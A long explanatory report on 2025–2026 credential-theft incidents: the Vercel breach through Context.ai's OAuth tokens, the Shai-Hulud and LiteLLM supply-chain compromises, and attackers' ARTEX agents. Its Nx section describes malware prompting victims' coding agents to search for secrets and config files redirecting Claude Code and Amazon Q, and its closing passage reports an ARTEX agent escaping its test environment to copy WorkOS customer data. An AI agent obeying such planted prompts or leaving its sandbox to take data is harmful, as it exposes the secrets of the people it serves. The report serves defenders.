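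To use a stolen refresh token, a thief normally also needs the secret that the product uses to identify itself to Google. Products often keep that secret on the same servers as the tokens, and Wiz raises the possibility that the intruder obtained it. If the intruder had only an access token, that token would have stopped working within about an hour.

The vendor Polygraf AI points out in a comment published by SecurityBrief UK that using such a token does not trigger multi-factor authentication or appear in login logs. Companies can still find the grants in Google Workspace's records. Wiz gives instructions for using those records to list every user who approved Context.ai's application, check whether the token still works and review what the application did. But an administrator who does not know that the application exists has little reason to search for it.

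Vercel's administrators may well have been in that position. A company usually examines a supplier before buying its software, but this employee only had to sign up and approve access. Context.ai says the employee chose "Allow All", and that Vercel's settings appear to have let one person grant such broad permissions in its Google Workspace. Vercel emphasises that the attack began at Context.ai and may have affected hundreds of the application's users at many organisations. CyberScoop notes that each company at least partly blames the other.

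Both have a point. Context.ai lost the tokens and did not notice for weeks, while Vercel had apparently left the approval to its employees. However, neither failure explains why an employee's account gave access to systems that could decrypt customers' secrets. Vercel could have limited the damage by restricting that access, even without knowing about Context.ai. Its customers could do less about the first two failures, since they had no say in which assistants Vercel's employees used.

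### Readable and unreadable variables

Vercel stores environment variables for its customers' websites, and many contain API keys or database passwords. Vercel encrypts all of these variables in storage, which protects them if someone steals a disk. The encryption did not stop an intruder who had access to systems that could decrypt them.

The exception was variables that customers had marked as sensitive. According to Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, the notice that introduced the setting, Vercel can decrypt those values only while it builds a customer's website, and customers cannot read them after saving them. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth Hoarding Problem* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder accessed any sensitive variables. The intruder could have read one customer's database password but not another's, depending only on whether the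 customer had marked it as sensitive.

A Vercel environment variable could be "non-sensitive" simply because nobody had marked it as sensitive. Vercel's *Sensitive Environment Variables*, its documentation from September 2024, shows that customers had to tick a box to make a variable sensitive, unless the team's owner had turned on a policy that required it. Chief executive Guillermo Rauch's description of the readable variables could therefore mislead. In a post quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), he wrote that Vercel has a capability to "designate environment variables as ‘non-sensitive’", which sounds as if customers had deliberately classified those values as harmless. Vercel's bulletin tells customers to treat API keys, database credentials and signing keys stored as non-sensitive variables as potentially exposed.

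Vercel's "sensitive" setting did not work for variables in the development environment, which programmers use while writing code. If a customer applied it to a variable that existed in both development and production, Vercel made the production version sensitive and created an ordinary variable with the same name for development. A team that used the same key in both places would still have had a readable copy of its production key, even after marking it sensitive.

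Vercel has since made new production variables sensitive by default in version 51.8.0 of its command-line tool, according to the release notes. Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, updated in August 2026, describes how customers choose between "Config", which stays readable, and "Secret", which does not. Secrets now work in development too, and teams can require each production secret to differ from the value used elsewhere.

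These changes make it harder to leave a key readable by accident, but customers can still choose the wrong type. Vercel has also dropped the older policy that made every new production variable sensitive, because it covered harmless settings too. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* says a secret remains available to the customer's deployments. An intruder who can change a website's code could therefore probably still get the secret.

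Vercel tells customers to replace their keys before they delete a project or account, because a stolen key may still work at the service that issued it even after the project is gone. Changing a variable's type after the breach doesn't protect a key that the intruder has already copied either.

### The number of customers and the $2 million offer

Vercel has never published the number of customers affected. It first said that a limited subset was affected and told those customers to replace their credentials immediately. After searching its logs more broadly, it reported on 22 and 23 April that the intruder had compromised a small number of additional accounts, and that a small number of other accounts showed signs of compromise that seemed to have a different cause.

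TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed* (2026) quotes Rauch as saying that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai, and that malware was searching computers for keys to Vercel accounts and other services. According to SC Media's *Further Vercel customer data compromise confirmed*, he added that Vercel's logs repeatedly showed rapid requests listing non-sensitive variables after the attacker obtained such keys.

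Vercel says in its bulletin that the separate compromises do not appear to have started on its systems or to continue the April attack. The same attacker could still be responsible, but Vercel has not published evidence of that. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

Someone using the name of the well-known hacking group ShinyHunters offered data from Vercel for $2 million on the criminal forum BreachForums. SecurityWeek's *Next.js Creator Vercel Hacked* (2026) dates the offer to 19 April and reports that the seller claimed to have databases, access keys, employee accounts and source code. The seller suggested a buyer could use the data for the largest supply-chain attack ever, meaning an attack that reaches many victims through software they already trust. Vercel's open-source packages would be an obvious route, but Vercel, working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, found no tampering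 in them.

The real ShinyHunters group denied any involvement. Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It’s Not Involved* (2026) quotes the group's statement that impostors had run BreachForums since the FBI seized the forum in October 2025. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, also thought the seller was probably an impostor.

It is also unclear whether the $2 million was a ransom. ITPro's *Everything we know about the Vercel data breach so far* reports that the seller claimed to have contacted Vercel and demanded that amount. Vercel told TechCrunch that it had received no communication from the seller (*App host Vercel says it was hacked and customer data stolen*).

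The data on offer could have been real even though the name was false. TechRadar's *'We've identified a security incident'* reports that the offer included 580 employee records. According to Hackread, Vercel confirmed that the intruder had accessed employee information, but the company's bulletin doesn't mention this. Vercel has not confirmed that source code or databases were stolen. The forum post later disappeared.

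### What the agents contributed

Context.ai held access to its users' accounts so that its agents could work there, and whoever stole a token gained that access. In the confirmed steps, no agent made a mistake, and the intruder did not need to deceive one. A calendar application that stored the same kind of token could have exposed Vercel in the same way. Wiz notes that Midnight Blizzard, a group it describes as state-aligned, had earlier misused OAuth applications to keep its access to Microsoft.

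The grant was probably broader because the product was an AI assistant. A calendar application can work with access to just a calendar, but the developer of an assistant meant to act across a user's applications has reason to request much more, and a user who wants to see what it can do has reason to approve everything at once. Neither company has published the list of permissions, so outsiders can't tell how many of them the agents needed.

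Rauch also strongly suspected that the attackers used AI, because they moved quickly and understood Vercel's systems well. A skilled person with a prepared script could do the same, and Vercel has published no further evidence.

A larger theft in August 2025 worked in much the same way. The sales software company Salesloft owned Drift, a chat agent that businesses connected to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Google warns that mass data theft hitting Salesloft AI agent has grown* reports that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. They searched this data for AWS keys and other credentials. The Stack's *Google says Salesloft Drift compromised Workspace accounts* reports that the attackers also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

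Drift's customers were easier to identify than Context.ai's users because the businesses had generally connected Drift themselves. According to Polygraf AI, the Drift attackers entered hundreds of customer environments. Context.ai names only Vercel as an affected company.

The stolen OAuth tokens were easier to shut off in both cases because each belonged to a known application. Salesforce disabled Drift's connections for all its customers at once. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, who traced the application in Vercel's warning to Context.ai, told Help Net Security that Google had deleted the account behind the application. But neither Salesforce nor Google could cancel the keys that attackers had already found in customers' data or Vercel's variables. The owners had to replace the keys at each service that had issued them.

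## Shai-Hulud and LiteLLM: software packages that collect secrets

Vercel found no tampering in its open-source packages, but attackers have put malware into hundreds of other packages. A package is a bundle of code that developers download from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Malware in a package steals much the same things as an infostealer, but it arrives through a routine installation command and also reaches the servers where companies build and test their software.

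### How a package steals credentials

An npm package can contain a script that npm runs during installation. The script runs under the account of whoever started the installation, so it can read every file and environment variable that account can read. A Python package can add a start-up file that runs whenever Python starts, even for a program that doesn't use the package. Malware in either kind of package doesn't have to break through any protection, because the user's own command started it.

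Most packages also depend on other packages, which the installer fetches automatically. A developer who wants one package may therefore run code from dozens of people they have never heard of.

The malware searches the places where developers' tools normally store credentials. In March 2026, an infected version of LiteLLM, a popular AI package, searched folders including those for SSH keys, Git logins, and credentials for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds (Willison, 2026). A later infected version also looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

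### A worm that publishes itself

A worm is malware that spreads on its own. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) describes the second of two npm worms called Shai-Hulud, which appeared on 24 November 2025, about two months after the first.

The worm spread using stolen publishing tokens, which let the holder release new versions of a package. When it reached a package maintainer's computer, it could use the maintainer's token to release infected versions of their packages. Anyone who installed one of those versions ran the malware too, and some of those people maintained packages of their own, which the worm could then infect in the same way.

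Datadog counted 796 infected packages, with a combined total of more than 20 million downloads a week. The download figure shows how popular the packages were, not how many infected copies people installed. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) found that two packages caused over 60% of the infections. In 99% of cases, the malware ran from a script that npm starts before it installs the package, so testing the package after installation would have been too late.

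The malware used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository and upload the stolen secrets to it, where anyone could read them until GitHub removed the repository. If the victim had no GitHub token, the malware searched GitHub for an earlier victim's repository, took the token stored there and uploaded the secrets through that token's account. A company therefore could not tell from a repository's owner whose secrets it contained.

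GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 infected machines and found 33,185 different secrets. The malware's list was about ten times as long, but many entries were false positives, including some from the malware's code. GitGuardian confirmed that 3,760 of the secrets, about 11%, were still valid. More had probably worked when they were stolen, because many owners seem to have replaced theirs before GitGuardian checked. Of the infected machines, 56% held ten or fewer secrets, and 405 held more than 100.

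Build servers, which compile and test software automatically, made up 59% of the infected machines. Wiz used a different method and also found that developers' own machines were a minority, at 23% of infections. Build servers are valuable to a thief because they often hold the keys for releasing software, and usually nobody is watching when they install a package.

The valid secrets included 1,071 GitHub tokens, only 104 of which were the newer kind that an owner can limit to particular repositories. GitHub tokens are probably overrepresented, since the malware needed one for each upload, but this does not explain why so few were the newer kind. About a week after the attack began, Wiz found that more than 60% of the stolen npm tokens still worked. Anyone who had copied them from the public repositories could have used them to infect more packages.

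### Nx: malware that asks the victim's agent for help

Three months earlier, attackers had used coding agents to search for secrets. On 26 August 2025, they released an infected version of Nx, a tool that developers use to build and test software, followed by seven more. The malware looked for AI tools installed on the victim's computer, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It prompted them to search the computer for tokens, SSH keys, environment variable files and cryptocurrency wallets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*.

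The infected versions were available for five hours and 20 minutes. The malware uploaded what it collected to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. In a second wave, attackers used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

The agents gave the malware no extra access, since it was already running under the user's account. They were probably useful because the attackers could describe what they wanted in ordinary language instead of listing every file name, and because an agent might recognise a password that a fixed search would miss. But an agent can refuse such a request. The second Shai-Hulud worm used TruffleHog, a conventional program for finding secrets, which avoided that risk but produced the many false positives that GitGuardian had to remove.

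### Why thieves want a model gateway

The LiteLLM package can also run as a model gateway, a server that passes requests to several AI providers and stores the keys for all of them. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that the gateway also manages users' permissions and tracks costs. Storing the keys on the gateway means a company doesn't have to put them in every application and on every laptop, but an intruder who takes over the gateway gets them all at once.

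The keys are also easy to turn into money. Check Point, a security company quoted in TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, points out that whoever holds them can use AI providers directly at the owner's expense, with no further login. Usage on the two stolen keys that Wiz traced, which did not come from LiteLLM, totaled more than $100,000 at list prices, according to Infobae.

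Check Point found two flaws in LiteLLM. One let any user of a gateway, even one with read-only rights, take control of it. The other let a user redirect the gateway's requests to their own server, which then received the provider's key. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers have also searched running gateways for the master key, which gives administrator access.

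### The March compromise

In March 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's build process installed Trivy automatically. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish an infected version of Trivy. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the infected version gave the group LiteLLM's publishing tokens for PyPI, which it used on 24 March to release two infected versions of LiteLLM. In its *Security Update*, last revised that month, LiteLLM says it believes the attack came through Trivy.

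LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but it told anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check for them. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* (2026) reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

In August, Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data. The company linked files from build servers to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. Another security company, CloudSEK, found a similar number of organisations, but stressed that it had counted exposed organisations rather than confirmed breaches. Some files contain passwords and keys with nothing to identify their owner, so Hudson Rock cannot warn everyone affected.

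### The October compromise

The second attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when a configuration file containing the master key to one installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform ended up in a public GitHub repository. LiteLLM runs some of its own agents on this platform. The team quickly removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the exposed keys, but it never revoked the master key, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

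On 10 October, an attacker used that key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. LiteLLM had supplied the token so that its agents could propose code changes, which requires few permissions. But the token came from the command-line login of the GitHub organisation's owner, and nobody had restricted its permissions, so it gave the attacker the owner's access to every LiteLLM repository. If the agents had used a separate account that could only propose changes, the attack would probably have stopped here, even though the master key still worked.

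The same evening, the attacker ran automated jobs in LiteLLM's repositories that stole similar tokens from two engineers. Eleven days later, the attacker switched off the protection on the release code and pointed the release pipeline at an almost identically named copy of the project. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

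LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the infected version, 1.107.0. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have revealed the infection. The version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims may be much smaller.

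The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine. Besides files and browser logins, it tried to copy the providers' keys from the databases of LiteLLM gateways. Researchers at the security company Socket caution that although the code shows the attacker wanted these keys, it doesn't show whether the attempt to copy them succeeded at any particular gateway. Other stolen credentials did work, and about four and a half hours after the first data left victims' machines, the attacker was testing AWS credentials for access to AI models.

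LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had found the stolen tokens in a gateway's logs, because Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in text that the gateway records. Early reports, including IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, repeated this theory. On 23 October, LiteLLM said that parts of its first updates had been wrong or incomplete, and published the account involving the master key.

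### Are the two attacks connected?

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Infected version of Trivy | Master key that LiteLLM had not revoked |
| Credentials used for the release | PyPI publishing tokens | GitHub tokens |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | About 47,000 | About 49,000 |
| Public Docker images | Not affected | Infected |
| Attacker | TeamPCP | Unknown |

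The March thieves cannot have taken the master key in the original theft, because LiteLLM did not leak it until two months later. Both attacks used a Python start-up file, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). This is weak evidence of a common attacker, since researchers had described the method publicly in March and anyone could have copied it. TeamPCP might still have been responsible for both.

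The first attack influenced how the second one worked. After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to Trusted Publishers, an arrangement in which PyPI accepts a package from a named pipeline instead of from anyone with a stored token. A stolen PyPI token was no longer enough to upload a package, but the October attacker had the owner's GitHub token, which gave control of the pipeline.

### Agents that install packages

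Coding agents install packages as part of ordinary work. If a program fails because a package is missing, the obvious fix is to install it, and an agent with permission to run commands may do so without asking. Even if nobody deceives the agent and it chooses a well-known package for a good reason, it can still receive an infected version, which then runs with the developer's access to keys and files.

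Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the malware used in the March attack after the LiteLLM package crashed inside Cursor, an AI coding tool, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). McMahon had not asked for LiteLLM. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the installation to an MCP plugin that depended on it. The model may have played no part in the installation, since the software that starts a plugin can fetch its dependencies automatically.

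This one case does not show how often agents install harmful packages. According to CryptoSlate, 2,337 PyPI packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the infected versions. An agent that installed any of those roughly 2,050 packages in March, while the infected versions were available, could have received the malware even if its install command didn't mention LiteLLM.

Opening a project can be as dangerous as installing a package. According to GitGuardian, Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, started any MCP server listed in a project's configuration file without asking the developer. In Wiz's demonstration, a malicious project used this flaw to run a program that inherited the developer's live AWS credentials. A malicious project could also redirect Claude Code's requests, sending the developer's Anthropic key to an attacker before the tool asked whether to trust the project.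 Amazon and Anthropic have fixed these flaws.

### Pinned versions, delayed updates and isolated builds

Defenders reply that ordinary precautions would have stopped much of this. The simplest is to pin each package by naming the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway and everything it needs, escaped the March attack because its dependencies were pinned. In October, the attacker infected the image and moved the label "latest" to the infected copy, which exposed users who relied on that label. Pinning also helps less when an agent first adds a package, because there is no earlier version to keep. The agent would need a list of approved versions.

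A company can also wait a few days before installing any new version. PyPI or npm removed the infected versions of Nx and LiteLLM within hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided all three attacks. Shai-Hulud peaked on its first morning but was still infecting new victims six days later, so a short delay would have prevented many of its infections but perhaps not all. Waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware first. In October, a researcher at the security company Upwind reported the infected version 27 minutes after its release, but in March the discovery depended on a crash. Waiting also delays urgent repairs, such as LiteLLM's fixes for the flaws Check Point found, unless the company makes exceptions.

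Okta's *LiteLLM supply chain attack* recommends that companies fetch packages through a central service that scans them before developers can install them. This would also cover agents if they cannot download directly from the public registry. The scanner may still miss new malware.

Isolated builds limit the damage when these checks fail. A company can install and test packages in a temporary environment that contains no credentials and has no open connection to the internet, so malware has little to steal and no way to send it out. An agent can work in the same kind of environment, but it then needs another way to reach the services its task requires. Isolation is harder for a package's publisher, whose pipeline needs permission to release software. LiteLLM added isolated environments after March, but in October the attacker controlled the pipeline itself.

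## ARTEX: attackers' agents that search for and use leaked keys

LiteLLM's master key was in a public GitHub repository only briefly, but it still worked when an attacker used it four and a half months later. During 2026, attackers began using agents to find and try leaked keys like this one. The best-known software for this is ARTEX, which the GitHub user Autumn-27 published on 26 July 2026.

ARTEX is a penetration-testing framework, meaning software for finding a system's weaknesses by breaking into it with the owner's permission. The operator describes a goal in plain language, and several AI agents plan the steps and carry them out. The agents rely on well-known security tools, and Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX.

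### From testers to attackers

Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). On 7 October, CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to break into a South Korean finance company, probably for money. ARTEX's author denied involvement and withdrew the source code, but GitHub users had already copied it more than 12,000 times. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework to their arsenal* reports that ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and started selling a professional version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

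Microsoft has named six groups that use ARTEX, some state-backed and some financially motivated. One is Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into at least eight US telecommunications companies. CrowdStrike found that another China-linked group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, most of them government and defence bodies. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside only nine of those organisations. A person steered the agents at the important decisions.

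### How fast the agents work

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft described an agent that searched public GitHub and found an application's client secret, which works like a password for a service principal. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent was taking data from a key vault in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Companies store secrets in key vaults, so a thief who opens one may gain many more credentials.

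Some of the agent's requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong API version. About 28 seconds later, it succeeded with the right one, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article that GitGuardian sponsored and its staff wrote. GitGuardian considers this correction more significant than the five-minute figure because the agent made it without human help. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average.

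Reports differ on whether ARTEX was responsible. GitGuardian's article places the case in a campaign built on ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* argues that Microsoft attributes the case only to agentic software in general. The summary of Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) names ARTEX as the tool attackers used to search GitHub, but attributes what followed to "agents operating on behalf of threat actors". This links ARTEX to the campaign but does not establish that it carried out the theft from the vault.

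CyberInsider dates Google's best-known case to the second quarter of 2026, before ARTEX's release, so it cannot have involved ARTEX. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and built a group of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and files of written instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses and collected credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that they also fixed errors and changed network addresses without an operator. According to Techzine, the attacker built and ran the campaign in less than six hours and stole thousands of credentials from third parties. That time includes building the tool, so it is not comparable with Microsoft's five minutes.

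According to a machine-generated summary by OffSeq (2026), Google also described a server left exposed to the internet that attackers used to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets. This case was separate from the six-hour campaign.

GitGuardian tested how well a version of ARTEX without a secrets scanner could find secrets. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some of them in old versions of files. The agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated the repository. It began looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for an assessment of the repository's security. The model then refused to use the credentials, so the test measures only discovery. ARTEX works with any model, so an attacker whose model refuses can try another.

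Some thieves are even faster. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy computers that offered fake AWS credentials, which alert their owner when used. Over six days, six machines took 53 of these credentials and tried each one within ten seconds on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. An ordinary script could do this, because it only has to copy a key and send one request. An agent is more useful when the key's purpose is unclear or the first request fails.

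### Stolen keys that pay for more searching

A thief can use stolen AI access immediately, as happened at METR, or resell it. A thief who steals a company's database password still has to find data worth selling and someone to buy it. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has seen attackers steal access to both paid AI services and cloud computing.

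Attackers who run agents also need access to models. Each step an agent takes requires at least one request to a model, so a campaign against hundreds of systems could be expensive. Amazon found a group that was using stolen keys to avoid this cost.

The evidence came from Amazon's decoy computers, which captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026, according to a summary by Amazon's CJ Moses. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the decoys imitated services that give access to language models. The requests contained the agents' working memory, including records of their attacks. An agent normally sends this memory to its model with each request, so the agents probably mistook the decoys for real model services and tried to run on them.

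In the main campaign, the agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications and model gateways, including LiteLLM gateways. They took the API keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. They then ran further searches using model requests billed to those keys. The operators of one campaign told the agents to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Many of the owners had probably never assessed what their own keys could reach.

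Moses gives the two dates as the period in which the decoys captured requests, although Cybernews treats them as the beginning and end of the campaign. The thefts may have started earlier or continued afterwards. The agents' records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the attackers did not necessarily breach all of them. Amazon connects the activity to several China-linked groups with moderate confidence, partly because the prompts were in simplified Chinese and the software used Chinese time-zone settings.

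The arrangement weakens one of the ordinary limits on an attacker, the cost of continuing after most attempts have failed. Owners can restore that limit by cancelling the stolen keys or capping the spending on each key.

### The supply of working keys

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, or about 78,500 a day. More than 1.2 million of them were for AI services, 81% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026). Leaks of credentials for OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models through one API, grew more than 48-fold.

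Coding agents may be adding to the number of leaked keys. In 2025, code changes that listed Claude Code as a co-author leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate on public GitHub. GitGuardian attributes this to the speed of AI-assisted development, which leaves less time to decide where to store keys, rather than to a problem specific to one tool. The comparison can't separate the agent's effect from that of its users, who may be building more projects that need keys.

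The total for 2025 does not show how many of the secrets work. For that, the better evidence is GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the secrets valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Taking the middle of 2022 as the starting point, the retest came about 3.5 years later. If owners had cancelled keys at a steady rate, the time for half of them to stop working would be:

3.5 × ln 2 / (−ln 0.64) ≈ 5.4 years

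The actual rate is unlikely to be steady, because owners may cancel a key the same day if they notice the leak, or never if they don't. The sample also leaves out keys that owners cancelled before GitGuardian could test them, so the 5.4-year figure understates a newly leaked key's chance of early cancellation.

In September 2026, GitGuardian found 474 leaked GitHub App keys that still worked, including some with administrator access (Mascellino, 2026, *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*). A GitHub App is a program that organisations install to work in their repositories, so one key may give access to the repositories of many organisations.

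Many owners respond to a leak by deleting the key from the file, but it stays in the repository's history. In GitGuardian's test, the agent recovered an AWS key that the researchers had added to the code and removed in the next change. A leaked key keeps working until the owner cancels it with the service that issued it.

### First use before revocation

A leaked key can cause harm only if someone uses it before the owner cancels it. Let *W* be the time from the leak until an attacker finds the key, *A* the time from finding it to the first harmful use, and *R* the time from the leak until the owner cancels it. Harm is possible only if:

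*W* + *A* < *R*

The attacker can then use the key for the remaining time, *R* − (*W* + *A*). Microsoft's five minutes started when the search began, so they include the time the agent spent looking for the key but not the time the key had already been public.

The following example uses invented numbers. An attacker finds a key six hours after it leaks. A person with many keys to sort through takes another two days to use this one, and an agent takes another five minutes. The person therefore first uses the key 54 hours after the leak, and the agent first uses it after 6 hours and 5 minutes.

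| The owner cancels the key after | Time the person can use it | Time the agent can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None | None |
| 8 hours | None | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| 7 days | 4 days 18 hours | 6 days 17 hours 55 minutes |
| 3 years | Almost 3 years | Almost 3 years |

The agent's speed changes the outcome only if the owner cancels the key between about 6 and 54 hours after the leak. Many reasonably careful companies probably fall into this range, because they notice and deal with a leak within a day or two. GitGuardian argues that a company that replaces keys in a weekly maintenance window will always be too slow, and recommends automatic rotation. In this example, the weekly window would also have been too slow to stop the human attacker.

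Speed matters much less for keys that have worked since 2022, because even a slow attacker has had years to use them. The greater danger with these keys is that agents make it practical to examine old code that no person would have had time to read. Scripts have long been able to find a key and test whether it works, but an agent can also work out what the key is for and what to do with it.

Cancelling the key after the first use may not end the intrusion, since the thief may already have created or found other credentials. GitGuardian therefore advises owners to check the logs for new keys, accounts and permissions that the stolen identity created. Owners also need to know which applications depend on a key before they cancel it, or they may shut down their own service. Finding that out takes time, which increases *R*.

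### What one machine identity can open

The attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for companies that manage other firms' computers, shows how much one application's credentials can access. Its Cloud Backup service has permission to access customers' tenants, their separate areas of Microsoft's cloud. The service signs in with its own credentials, without a user, so a customer's multi-factor authentication does not stop someone who steals those credentials from using them.

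IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that ConnectWise found unauthorised access to credentials linked to the service. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group that then used the credentials to try to enter customers' Microsoft 365 environments. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, Microsoft reported on 21 October that the group had used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants.

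That number is a count of targets. Most of the group's attempts failed, and Microsoft did not publish how many customers were compromised. It did find that Storm-0940 had gained privileged access at multiple organisations, in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them. According to GitGuardian's article, an FBI alert in November also gives the three-hour figure, but Cybernews notes that the alert only summarises 11 earlier reports, so the FBI may have repeated Microsoft's finding.

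Microsoft's summary also gives a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute for the 2,250 tenants, but in its detailed findings that is the peak rate of a separate attack, in which the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. That attack produced more than 151,000 failed logins and, according to IBTimes UK, no successful ones. Storm-0940 must therefore have got in by other means, probably including the stolen application credentials.

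ConnectWise reported that its existing backups remained encrypted and isolated and showed no sign of compromise, although it needed days to restore the service. Isolating the backups could not protect tenants that had given the application direct access.

In another attack, an intruder used two service principals to delete part of a company's Azure environment. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-3168, a separate attacker, and found signs of automation in its timing. The security company Sysdig had earlier found plain-language reasoning in the attacker's code, which suggests that a language model was involved. The article does not mention ARTEX.

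The attacker used one of the two identities to map the environment for about 15.5 hours, with more than 300 successful operations, and the other to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes. These included over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of them within about seven minutes. The attacker deleted most of the storage accounts it targeted, along with a key vault, and collected storage access keys, which would have kept working even if the service principal had been disabled.

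Resource locks and deletion protection on storage blocked some of the attempts. No one can delete a locked resource until someone with permission removes the lock. The stolen identity had Azure's Contributor role, which can delete most things but can't remove locks. Like the 48-hour delay at Railway, a lock works even when the credential is valid and its permissions are too broad.

The company's SQL databases survived because the attacker used an API version the service did not support. This was luck, since the agent in Microsoft's five-minute case corrected the same kind of mistake in 28 seconds. One service principal's secret had appeared in a public GitHub issue, but Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker used it to get in.

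### Noisy tools and quiet logins

These tools are usually easy to notice. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that they "trade stealth for speed", Help Net Security reports. They send a lot of traffic and interact with almost everything they find. Microsoft likewise found that ARTEX stands out in logs because it sends bursts of varied requests, retries rapidly and moves quickly from one stage of an attack to the next. Defenders have to look for this behaviour rather than rely on network addresses, which attackers can easily change.

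Failed logins make an agent easiest to detect before it has a working key. A security team can hardly miss 151,000 of them, but an agent with a valid application credential doesn't produce any. GitGuardian notes that its traffic then looks like normal application traffic. The agent may still behave differently from the real application. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that from 28 October Microsoft saw a single network address signing in to customers' tenants with compromised application credentials. Microsoft and GitGuardian advise companies to search for one source that signs in as several service principals.

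Arete, an incident response company, points out that ARTEX may set off many alerts but leaves little time to act on them. If someone reads an alert an hour later, a five-minute theft or a seven-minute deletion is already over. Decoys can delay an agent because it tends to investigate whatever it finds. Microsoft reports that decoys reduced the attack traffic reaching real systems.

The advantage may not last. The National Cyber Security Centre warns that developers could make future tools stealthy, and Google's researchers predicted in autumn 2026 that stealthier, fully autonomous attacks would begin within three to six months.

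Some companies do not notice even current tools. In November, WorkOS, which provides services for software developers, confirmed that an ARTEX agent had copied customer data from one of its internal sales applications. The agent had escaped from the isolated environment where a security researcher was testing it. The application was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for use on developers' own computers. WorkOS's monitoring did not flag the intrusion, but the researcher came forward and deleted the data.

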